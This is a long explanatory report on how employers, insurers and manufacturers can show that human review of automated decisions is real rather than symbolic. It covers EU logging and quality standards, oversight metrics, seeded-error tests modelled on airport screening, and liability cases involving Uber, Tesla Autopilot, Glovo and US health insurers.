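Logs are recorded during actual use, but they mostly describe the software. The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, lists three purposes for them: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor its product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system's operation. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail to verify that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose.

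A log could meet that description without recording anything about the manager's work. For example, it might show that the software scored an applicant 38 at noon and sent a rejection at six, but not whether anyone opened the video. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a match, and the draft has a separate clause on these logs. There is no such express rule for hiring software.

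Two details in the draft could make logs more useful for investigating a manager's review. The draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a provider might choose to log a rejection that was sent although nobody had played the recording. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the draft also requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. In hiring, that may take longer than six months, because a pattern of lower scores for one accent may emerge only after several rounds of recruitment.

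The draft is not yet binding. The standards bodies opened it for comment on 28 May 2026 and listed 30 May 2027 as its publication date.

EN 18286, CEN's standard on quality management, is further along. National standards bodies finished voting on it on 11 June 2026. Its catalogue entry that month gave 4 August 2026 as the publication date and listed it as not harmonised, so following it did not yet create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard covers organisations that provide AI systems, including how they monitor their products and correct faults. An employer that buys certified software therefore gets some assurance about the provider's management, but none about the reviews carried out by its own manager.

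The employer can obtain better records by contract. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises buyers to find out which logs they will receive, whether they can reconstruct the path to a decision, and whether the system stores the reason for each override. An employer should settle this before buying, because it cannot recover events the software never recorded.

### What common metrics can prove

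The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists several measures of oversight, including the error detection rate, the frequency of overrides, reaction times and agreement between reviewers. The EDPS published it in May as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not as a formal test of compliance. Of these measures, only the detection rate directly shows whether reviewers catch errors. It is also the hardest to obtain, so organisations may be tempted to report the others instead.

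Overrides are easy to count. The managers in the earlier example reviewed 10,000 applications, corrected 300 of the software's 500 errors and spoiled 95 correct outputs. They made 395 overrides, a rate of 3.95 percent. Somebody who overrode outputs at random could have the same rate:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers | 395 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
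| Somebody overriding at random | 395 | about 20 | about 375 | about 855 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

A regulator who saw only the override rate could not distinguish the managers from the random reviewer, who leaves more errors than no review would. DLA Piper notes that a low rate may indicate either an excellent system or excessive reliance on it. If the provider cut the software's error rate from 5 to 0.5 percent, the managers' override rate would drop from 3.95 to about 1.3 percent even if they worked exactly as before.

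The override rate can still disprove a claim about how many errors managers catch. Each override corrects at most one error, so if the software made 500 errors and managers overrode 100 outputs, they caught at most 20 percent of the errors. To calculate this limit, the employer needs a separate estimate of how often the software is wrong.

Written reasons help an auditor judge whether the overrides were justified, but they don't reveal missed errors. If she re-examined all 395 overrides, she would find the 95 mistaken ones but not the 200 errors among the 9,605 outputs the managers left alone. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling logs with different outcomes, and gives 10 percent as an example rate.

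Review time is stronger evidence that a review didn't happen than that it was done well. A manager who had a file open for five seconds can't have watched an applicant's three minutes of recorded answers, but one who had it open for ten minutes may have watched carefully or left her desk. Managers who know that their employer measures review time can also leave files open for longer.

Average review times can also hide uneven attention. A manager who spends 400 minutes on 400 applicants averages one minute each, which looks consistent but slightly rushed. But she may have spent five minutes on each of the 75 highest-scoring applicants and less than five seconds on each of the other 325. To detect the pattern the ICO found, in which managers barely look at red-rated candidates, an employer has to break review times down by score.

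Training records show that a manager attended a course, but attendance alone does not establish competence, which the October 2025 draft of CEN's quality-management standard defines as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when they received flawed advice. A test at the end of the course is better evidence, but its results may go out of date. The EDPS advises organisations to re-evaluate their oversight arrangements whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. For example, a manager who learned to spot mistakes by looking for garbled sentences may miss them if the updated system writes fluently.

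Disagreement between reviewers who work independently is informative, because when two managers reach opposite conclusions about the same transcript, at least one is wrong. Agreement proves less, because both may have accepted the same mistake. Agreement is also common by chance when overrides are rare. Two people who each override 3.95 percent of outputs at random would agree on about 92 percent of files. Two managers with the detection and false override rates in the example, making their mistakes independently, would agree on about 96 percent, and two who click "confirm" every time would agree on all of them.

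Successful complaints identify errors that the review missed, and an employer should investigate why it missed them. But the number of complaints also depends on how many applicants know they can complain, so an employer that improves its notices may receive more complaints even as its managers get better at reviewing.

### Finding the errors that reviewers missed

Reperformance on a random sample can provide the information missing from these metrics. In the example, a sample of 1,000 files would contain about 50 software errors, of which the managers would have caught about 30. An auditor who recognised all 50 could estimate the managers' detection rate at 60 percent, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. At five minutes a file, the work would take about 83 hours.

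The method becomes much less precise as the software improves. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the same sample would contain only about five errors. If the managers caught three of them, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 15 and 95 percent. The auditor may also miss the errors that the managers missed, and would then overestimate their detection rate.

Seeded error tests avoid both difficulties because the employer decides how many errors to plant and knows where they are. To test the hiring manager, it could have volunteers record answers as fictitious applicants, write accurate transcripts, and then add the kinds of mistakes the software makes. The altered transcripts would produce lower scores, and the files would appear in her usual queue. The system would record whether she corrected each score and remove the fictitious applicants before she made any appointments.

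The EDPS recommends running regular tests of this kind and recording both accuracy and speed, provided the tests don't harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. This allows more testing during ordinary work than the Spanish guideline, which confines deliberate errors to test environments. Fictitious applicants suit hiring because nobody loses a job if the manager rejects them, but a fictitious patient is harder to add to a hospital ward.

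### How airports test their screeners

Airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspection. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce the method at airport checkpoints under the name threat image projection.

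The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted image. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The system records each fictional item as found or missed. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose results fall below a threshold.

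Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

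However, screeners scored higher on the projected items than on the real ones, of which they found 79 percent on average. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90 percent of projected items should not be expected to detect 90 percent of real threats. Earlier research at another airport had found that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A hiring manager could similarly learn to recognise fictitious applicants by the lighting in their videos.

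Scores at the airport rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year, but the study could not separate the two explanations. Likewise, if an employer reuses the same 30 fictitious applicants every quarter, a rising score does not prove that its managers are improving.

Comparing individuals takes many tests. The airport needed about 100 projected items per person in each half-year to get even moderately reliable differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard for decisions that affect a screener, such as compulsory training, and meeting it would have required 214 items on average. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommended combining data and using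 a large set of representative items.

The airport's data lacked a false override rate. The system counted the bags that screeners stopped when no item had been projected, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Buser and colleagues suggest also inserting complete images of harmless bags. An employer would need to add an equivalent test, because a false override in hiring can do more harm than an unnecessary bag search.

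Seeding also changes the work it measures. Screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, and airports use projected items partly to keep screeners alert. If an employer added 100 seeded errors to 10,000 files that already contained 50 real ones, its managers would see errors three times as often. Their detection rate might improve, which would benefit applicants as long as the tests continued. But the result would be weaker evidence of how the managers performed before the tests began, or how they would perform after the tests ended.

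### What catching 29 out of 29 supports

Suppose the employer seeds 29 errors and the manager catches them all. If her true detection rate were 90 percent, the probability of this result would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7 percent, and if her rate were lower, the probability would be smaller still. The test therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 28 errors, the probability would be 5.2 percent, just over the 5 percent limit. Catching all of 20 errors would support a rate of only about 86 percent or higher.

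The standard is demanding, because a manager whose true catch rate is 95 percent would miss at least one of the 29 errors about three times in four. To allow for one miss, the employer has to seed 46 errors instead of 29.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- the seeded errors are as varied and as hard to notice as the software's real ones;
- the manager has the same chance of catching each, and finding one doesn't alert her to the next;
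- she cannot recognise the test files and works as she normally does;
- the employer fixes the number of errors in advance and reports every attempt.

If the errors are too obvious, the manager's score measures only her ability to catch obvious errors. Failures of the other assumptions can be harder to notice. A manager whose true catch rate is 90 percent has a 4.7 percent chance of passing one test, but if her employer repeats the test up to five times and keeps the best result, her chance rises to about 21 percent. If five managers share the 29 errors, a perfect result supports a claim about the team only when the files are divided as they were in the test. A manager who saw six errors and caught them all has shown only that her own rate is probably above about 61 percent.

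Knowing about the test can also distort the result. A manager who hears that the test is on Tuesday may watch every video that day and go back to glancing at transcripts on Wednesday. The airport's screeners also knew that the system monitored them, but the projected items continued throughout the four years, so they could not save their attention for a test day. An employer can tell managers that tests occur throughout the year without announcing the dates, which is fairer than testing them in secret and still gives them no reason to relax on particular days.

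A manager could also score 29 out of 29 by overriding every output, so the test has to include correct outputs. To support a false override rate of no more than 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, the manager would have to leave 299 out of 299 correct outputs unchanged.

A session with 29 wrong files and 299 correct ones would take about 27 hours at five minutes per file. Almost 9 percent of the files would be wrong, far more than with good software, so the manager would expect errors. If the employer instead put an error in one file in a hundred, the test would be more realistic but would require 2,900 files, or about six weeks of full-time reviewing. Much of that time would go to ordinary applications that somebody has to review anyway.

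### Checklists and empirical tests

An auditor could avoid most of this effort by using a checklist. Langer and colleagues, in their paper on testing compliance, describe checklists and empirical tests as opposite ends of a range. A checklist might confirm that a manager has been trained, that she has been told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. An empirical test would have her work with the system for a set time and measure whether she detects and corrects wrong outputs.

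Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can lead an auditor to assume that oversight works without showing that it does. They are also hard to complete, since an auditor could keep adding items about the manager's skills, working hours or screen design. Empirical tests measure the result of oversight directly, but they require people who can design and interpret them, and findings from hiring may not apply to credit scoring. An organisation might also have to repeat the tests whenever the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues also worry that small businesses, which may have no compliance department, may hesitate to use AI if they can't tell what the law requires.

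Both approaches are limited on questions of fairness, which lack a ground truth, or agreed right answer. An employer that has not chosen a standard of fairness cannot seed an "unfair" score, but it can still test whether managers are consistent by giving them pairs of fictitious files that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the managers correct low scores more often for men than for women, they treat the two groups differently, although the test doesn't show which files they judged correctly.

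Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept justifications written afterwards. An employer that gave its manager five seconds per file could later justify this by saying that long reviews cause fatigue. The employer would have less room for such justifications if it had to write down an acceptable detection rate before the test.

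As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are not clear enough. This would save money, but some of the worst arrangements produce clear results on a checklist. In the ICO's main case study, an auditor could have ticked the items for training and for access to candidates' answers without discovering that the manager only glanced at the red-rated files. It would be safer to require a test whenever the possible harm is serious enough, and to use the checklist beforehand to find missing preconditions. For example, there is little point in measuring a manager's detection rate if she has no access to the videos.

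The cost also depends on what the test is for. An experiment that compares several ways of explaining a score needs many participants and a specialist. Checking whether existing managers notice misheard sentences needs some recordings with correct answers and a way to insert the recordings into the queue. A provider could build that insertion tool once and supply it to all its customers, so each employer would pay mainly for its managers' time.

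### A model evidence file for the hiring case

The employer could collect its evidence in one file. The list below ranks that evidence by how well it shows whether the manager's review catches errors and can change the outcome.

| Rank | Item | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeded errors and correct files, mixed into ordinary work without notice | Her detection rate and false override rate for those kinds of files | Errors unlike the seeded ones, and fairness without an agreed standard |
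| 2 | An independent re-check of randomly chosen rejections and invitations against the videos | How many real errors remained after review | Errors that the second person also misses, and rates when errors are rare |
| 3 | A timed drill in which she stops a batch before it goes out | She has a working control and enough time to use it | Whether she would notice the problem herself |
| 4 | Corrected rejections and upheld complaints, with the cause of each | Particular errors that someone caught or missed | The share of all errors caught |
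| 5 | Videos opened and time spent, broken down by score | Which files she cannot have reviewed properly | Whether she paid attention to the others |
| 6 | Overrides with written reasons | A ceiling on the errors she corrected | The errors she accepted |
| 7 | Workload, permissions and results of training tests | Review was possible | Whether it took place |
| 8 | The oversight policy and the provider's instructions | Somebody planned and required the review | Whether the workflow allowed it |
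| 9 | Signatures and "confirm" clicks | Somebody using her account confirmed the output | Whether that person looked at anything else |

If the software makes many errors, the re-check may deserve to rank first because it uses real mistakes. Seeded tests measure the manager's detection rate, and viewing times can supplement them by showing whether she reviews ordinary files as carefully as the test files.

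Somebody outside the recruitment team should run the tests. The PCAOB staff regard testers as less objective if they report to the people responsible for the control. The manager's group leader also wants the vacancies filled. The file should include failed tests and what the employer did about them, because if it contains only successes, someone may have discarded the failures.

Each result also needs a date and a software version. When auditors test a financial control partway through the year, they must also establish whether it still works at the end of the year, and they need more evidence if a lot of time has passed or something significant has changed. Similarly, a detection rate measured in March is weak evidence of the rate in November if the provider replaced the transcription program in June.

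Different records are most useful when one applicant complains about her own rejection, because a manager who catches 90 percent of wrong scores may still have missed hers. These are the original video, the transcript, the score, the log of what the manager opened before confirming the score, and any reason the manager wrote down at the time.

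## How regulators and courts weigh human oversight

The evidence file for the hiring case would help the employer more in some legal disputes than in others. Proof of reasonable care can defeat a negligence claim, but it may only reduce a regulator's fine. It is generally no defence under strict product liability, where a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault.

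### Reasonable care in a negligence claim

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. To decide what was reasonable, American courts sometimes use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

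B < P × L

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans and expects it to miss one serious illness every ten years, costing the patient €500,000. The expected loss is €50,000 a year. If a doctor's check costs €20,000 a year and would catch every miss, the hospital would be negligent to skip it. But if doctors caught only 20 percent of the misses, the check would prevent €10,000 of expected loss a year, half of what it costs. An update that makes the software reject blurred scans might cost €5,000 and prevent €25,000 of expected loss. By this reasoning, the hospital would be negligent not to install the update, even if a doctor looked at every scan.

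Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to people who supervise AI and argues that their mere presence is not reasonable care. In his example, a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. The doctors cannot verify its output however long they look, so the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". A court might then find the hospital not negligent for omitting the check. But the hospital could hardly claim that a doctor's approval made the system safe, and the court could still ask whether the hospital should have used the system for that purpose.

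Htin, a lawyer, also worries that after an accident a court may assume in hindsight that somebody must have omitted a precaution, which gives companies little guidance beforehand. He proposes that deployers should be considered negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. He also proposes that following a widely recognised standard should count as initial evidence that a developer took reasonable care. He points to a Texas law that already protects developers who comply with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or with similar frameworks. Such protection may reward good procedure more than good results, because a developer can follow a framework without finding out how many errors its customers' reviewers catch.

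In Europe, negligence remains mostly a matter of national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed common rules for fault-based claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What the OECD expects of companies

International guidance can help a court or regulator decide what a careful company would do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published due diligence guidance for responsible AI. It is not binding, and it builds on six steps that the OECD had already recommended to companies in general. Applied to the hiring example, they would look roughly like this:

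1. The employer puts responsible conduct into its policies and management systems, for example by naming who may suspend the scoring software.
2. It identifies and assesses possible harm, such as lower scores for applicants with certain accents.
3. It stops, prevents or reduces that harm.
4. It tracks whether its measures work.
5. It communicates what it has done.
6. It provides a remedy, or cooperates in one, when it has caused or contributed to harm.

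Human oversight belongs mainly in the third step, as one of several measures, and a seeded error test in the fourth. An employer that only appointed a manager would have skipped half the process, and might also have chosen the wrong measure if better transcription would have prevented more harm. DLA Piper similarly advises companies to use human oversight for residual risk, not as a permanent workaround for an unsuitable system.

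Under the OECD's approach, companies should also deal with the most severe and likely harms first. An employer with a limited budget therefore has reason to have its manager study the rejections before the invitations, since a wrongful rejection usually does more harm.

### How regulators set fines

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of duties that include human oversight. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, again whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million under the AI Act and €80 million under the GDPR.

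Both laws require authorities to consider how responsible the company was, given the technical and organisational measures it took. A well-tested review process is an organisational measure, so an employer could use its evidence file to argue for a lower fine. Authorities also consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to limit the damage and how well it cooperated. Neither law sets a weight for any of these factors.

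Real review can also prevent a fine under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the article does not apply if the manager really decides. But if a regulator finds that her review is a formality, it may give the employer little credit for assigning her.

The file can also count against the employer. If a test in March showed that managers caught only 30 percent of errors and the employer changed nothing, a regulator would have good reason to call a breach in November negligent. Avoiding tests would not be safe either. The EU Court of Justice held in its Deutsche Wohnen judgment of December 2023 that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent breaches of the GDPR. A breach meets that standard if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR.

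Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million after finding that software scored riders and could reduce their access to work, and that riders had no adequate way to obtain human intervention or contest the results. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in September 2023 and sent the case back.

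The second fine, in November 2024, was €5 million and concerned more than 35,000 riders. The authority had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident and the company's system sent a message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking the terms. Anyone who knew of his death and read the message first would probably have stopped it. The authority again found that the company made automated decisions about riders without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

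In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated decisions to several customers with good credit whose credit card applications its software had rejected. The authority counted the company's later cooperation and improved procedures in its favour. The fine was for the missing explanations rather than for failing to catch errors, so the case does not show how much a working human review would have helped the company.

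No authority can yet fine a company for breaching Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act, because the earliest of those duties do not start until December 2027.

### Who has to prove that the review was real

The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so an employer that relies on human review of job applications needs evidence of that review. A rejected applicant can seldom show how long a manager looked at her file, and she may not have to. If she claims compensation, she must show that there was a breach and that it harmed her, but fault is presumed. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023 (case C-667/21) that the organisation escapes liability only by proving that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage.

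Under EU discrimination law, if an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, such as a marked difference in selection rates, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Evidence that a manager reviewed applications conscientiously helps the employer rebut a claim that it deliberately treated someone worse because of their origin. It helps less against a claim of indirect discrimination, which does not require intent. If the software marks down an accent common in one ethnic group and the manager cannot see the pattern from individual files, the employer may lose despite the manager's care, unless it can justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

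The clearest ruling on evidence of human review concerns drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber told the drivers they had broken its terms by committing fraud. They lost access to work and a significant part of their income. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber called the decisions final, and that the drivers argued software had made those decisions without meaningful human intervention.

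Uber drivers claimed that the decisions to deactivate their accounts were solely automated. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that its software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team in Kraków investigated, and two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and rejected the drivers' claim.

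The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023. It rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown that the team's work was more than symbolic. The team had made its decisions without speaking to the drivers, who might have explained the suspicious trips.

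Uber had offered evidence of how it designed the human review, but the court wanted evidence that the review worked in practice. Requiring two signatures did not help, even though it looks stricter on paper than requiring one. The court did not specify how many minutes of review or how many overrides would have been enough. A case file recording what each reviewer examined, with examples of flagged drivers the team had cleared, would have made the review much harder to dismiss as symbolic.

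The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain the dismissal of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case, reports that the penalty would grow by €4,000 a day until Uber complied.

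Uber now faces a broader claim in the Netherlands. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v. Uber B.V. en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a foundation's allegations that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. No court has ruled on these allegations.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive expressly covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

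An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. If doctors in a busy ward will foreseeably accept most of an AI system's dose recommendations, a manufacturer may struggle to defend a design that is safe only when they check every one.

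The manufacturer can escape liability on several grounds, but reasonable care is not one of them. The closest defence is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and member states may exclude even that. This defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on how hard the manufacturer looked, so a company that had tested its system with hundreds of doctors could still be liable for a defect its tests missed. The tests might help it argue separately that the product was safe enough.

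The Directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a reviewer's mistake to reduce what it owes the victim. Suppose a defective insulin system recommends a dangerous dose, a doctor approves it without noticing the error, and the patient suffers €100,000 in damage. The manufacturer is still liable to the patient for the full €100,000 because the doctor is a third party, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A court may reduce the award only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was also at fault.

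An injured patient rarely has the documents to prove a defect in software. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. Test results showing how often doctors missed wrong doses would be an obvious request.

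Several presumptions also help her. The manufacturer may rebut any of them.

| What the court has before it | What it presumes | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds its tests of the dose alarm |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The system lacks an override that the law requires |
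| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The pump delivers ten times the dose on its screen |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A patient's blood sugar collapses after an excessive dose |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can reconstruct how the software chose the dose, but other evidence points to a fault |

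Technical complexity isn't enough to trigger the last presumption, although Htin writes as if it were. The Directive also requires the claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely, so a patient can't win merely because the software is hard to understand.

A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act could plausibly trigger the presumption about safety requirements, because that article is a product requirement meant to protect health and safety. But its duties start a year or more after the Directive starts to apply. Until then, a patient harmed by a system with poor oversight functions would have to rely on other requirements or presumptions.

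The Directive does little for a rejected job applicant because a lost job is not among the harms it covers. Those are death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used for professional purposes. The Directive also does not make a hospital or employer liable simply for using a defective product, although one that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Other deployers can still face negligence, discrimination and data protection claims.

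### The supervising driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, an American jury considered a human supervisor's share of the blame for a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

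Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver had to watch the road and remain ready to take over. Tesla's defence relied on that duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence from before the trial, and much of it favoured the company:

- The car displayed a message telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel each time they engaged the steering function.
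- The manual said that the function was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver.
- McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit that Autopilot had set.
- He accepted that driving safely was his responsibility, and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked.

Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by doing his job as a supervisor.

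The plaintiffs used Tesla's data to argue that the company had designed a job that drivers would not do. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched off, which the company called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

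The same order reports that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but gave McGee no audible warning of them. Tesla also allowed drivers to engage Autopilot on two-lane county roads, despite the manual. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. It described a mismatch between weak controls on use and a system that took over much of the driving.

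A Tesla commercial shown before McGee bought his car said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it. But a company that tells the public its human supervisor is a formality weakens its later claim that the supervisor was a real safeguard.

The judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial. As Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains, she let the jury consider claims that the design was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash, which Tesla called speculative. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his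 phone even without Autopilot.

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. The jury awarded about $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The percentages don't show how much weight jurors gave to each alleged defect or to the company's publicity.

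McGee's negligence therefore saved Tesla about two thirds of the compensation. The new European Directive would not allow that reduction, because McGee was a third party to the people he hit. If a European court found that a defect had contributed to such a crash, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, even if the driver was more to blame. The manufacturer could then try to recover the driver's share from him.

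Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, so the verdict is not final. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, blames a reckless driver. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not yet customary: limits on where Autopilot works, cameras that monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. It adds that such braking could make cars stop for phantom threats and cause other collisions.

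Through this argument, considerations of care can return in a strict liability case. One of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. A manufacturer cannot win by showing that its engineers worked carefully, but it can try to show that every alternative was worse or unavailable. The limits on where Autopilot works, for example, would have worked without the driver's attention, so a jury that considered them practical in 2019 might well give less weight to Tesla's warnings.

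Florida's attorney general has also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied that the jury had enough evidence that defects contributed to the crash and that the driver was misled about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

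Tesla also told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. According to Electrek, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for this in October 2025. Under the European Directive, failing to disclose relevant evidence could itself lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

### Claims against American health insurers

Two groups of American lawsuits concern reviewers insurers employ to decide whether to pay for care. Neither group appears to have produced a ruling on whether the review was adequate, so the main facts remain disputed.

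The first concerns PxDx, a program Cigna used to check tests and treatments against the diagnoses for which it considered them justified. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used it to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued in California that July, alleging that doctors signed rejections in batches without opening the files, although the patients' health plans and state law required a real medical review.

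At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, about a year's work for 14 full-time doctors. If the figures are right, nobody could have read the patients' records. But an average calculated from batches does not show how long a doctor spent on any one case, or whether reading the record would have changed the result.

Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. The company also says PxDx does not deny patients care, because they have already received the treatment by the time of the review. That answers the charge that PxDx stopped treatment, but not the charge that a doctor's name appeared on decisions no doctor had considered. An unpaid bill can also harm a patient. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the California case to proceed.

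The second dispute concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care, such as in a nursing home, after they leave hospital. Families of patients insured by UnitedHealth sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used the estimates to end payment early, overruled patients' doctors, and pressed staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. If the allegations are true, employees were formally allowed to depart from the estimate but risked their jobs if they did.

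The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. This figure cannot show how often the system is wrong overall, because only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and those with strong cases may be more likely to do so. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 cases. Even so, an insurer that loses 90 percent of appeals has a strong reason to re-examine a sample of unchallenged denials.

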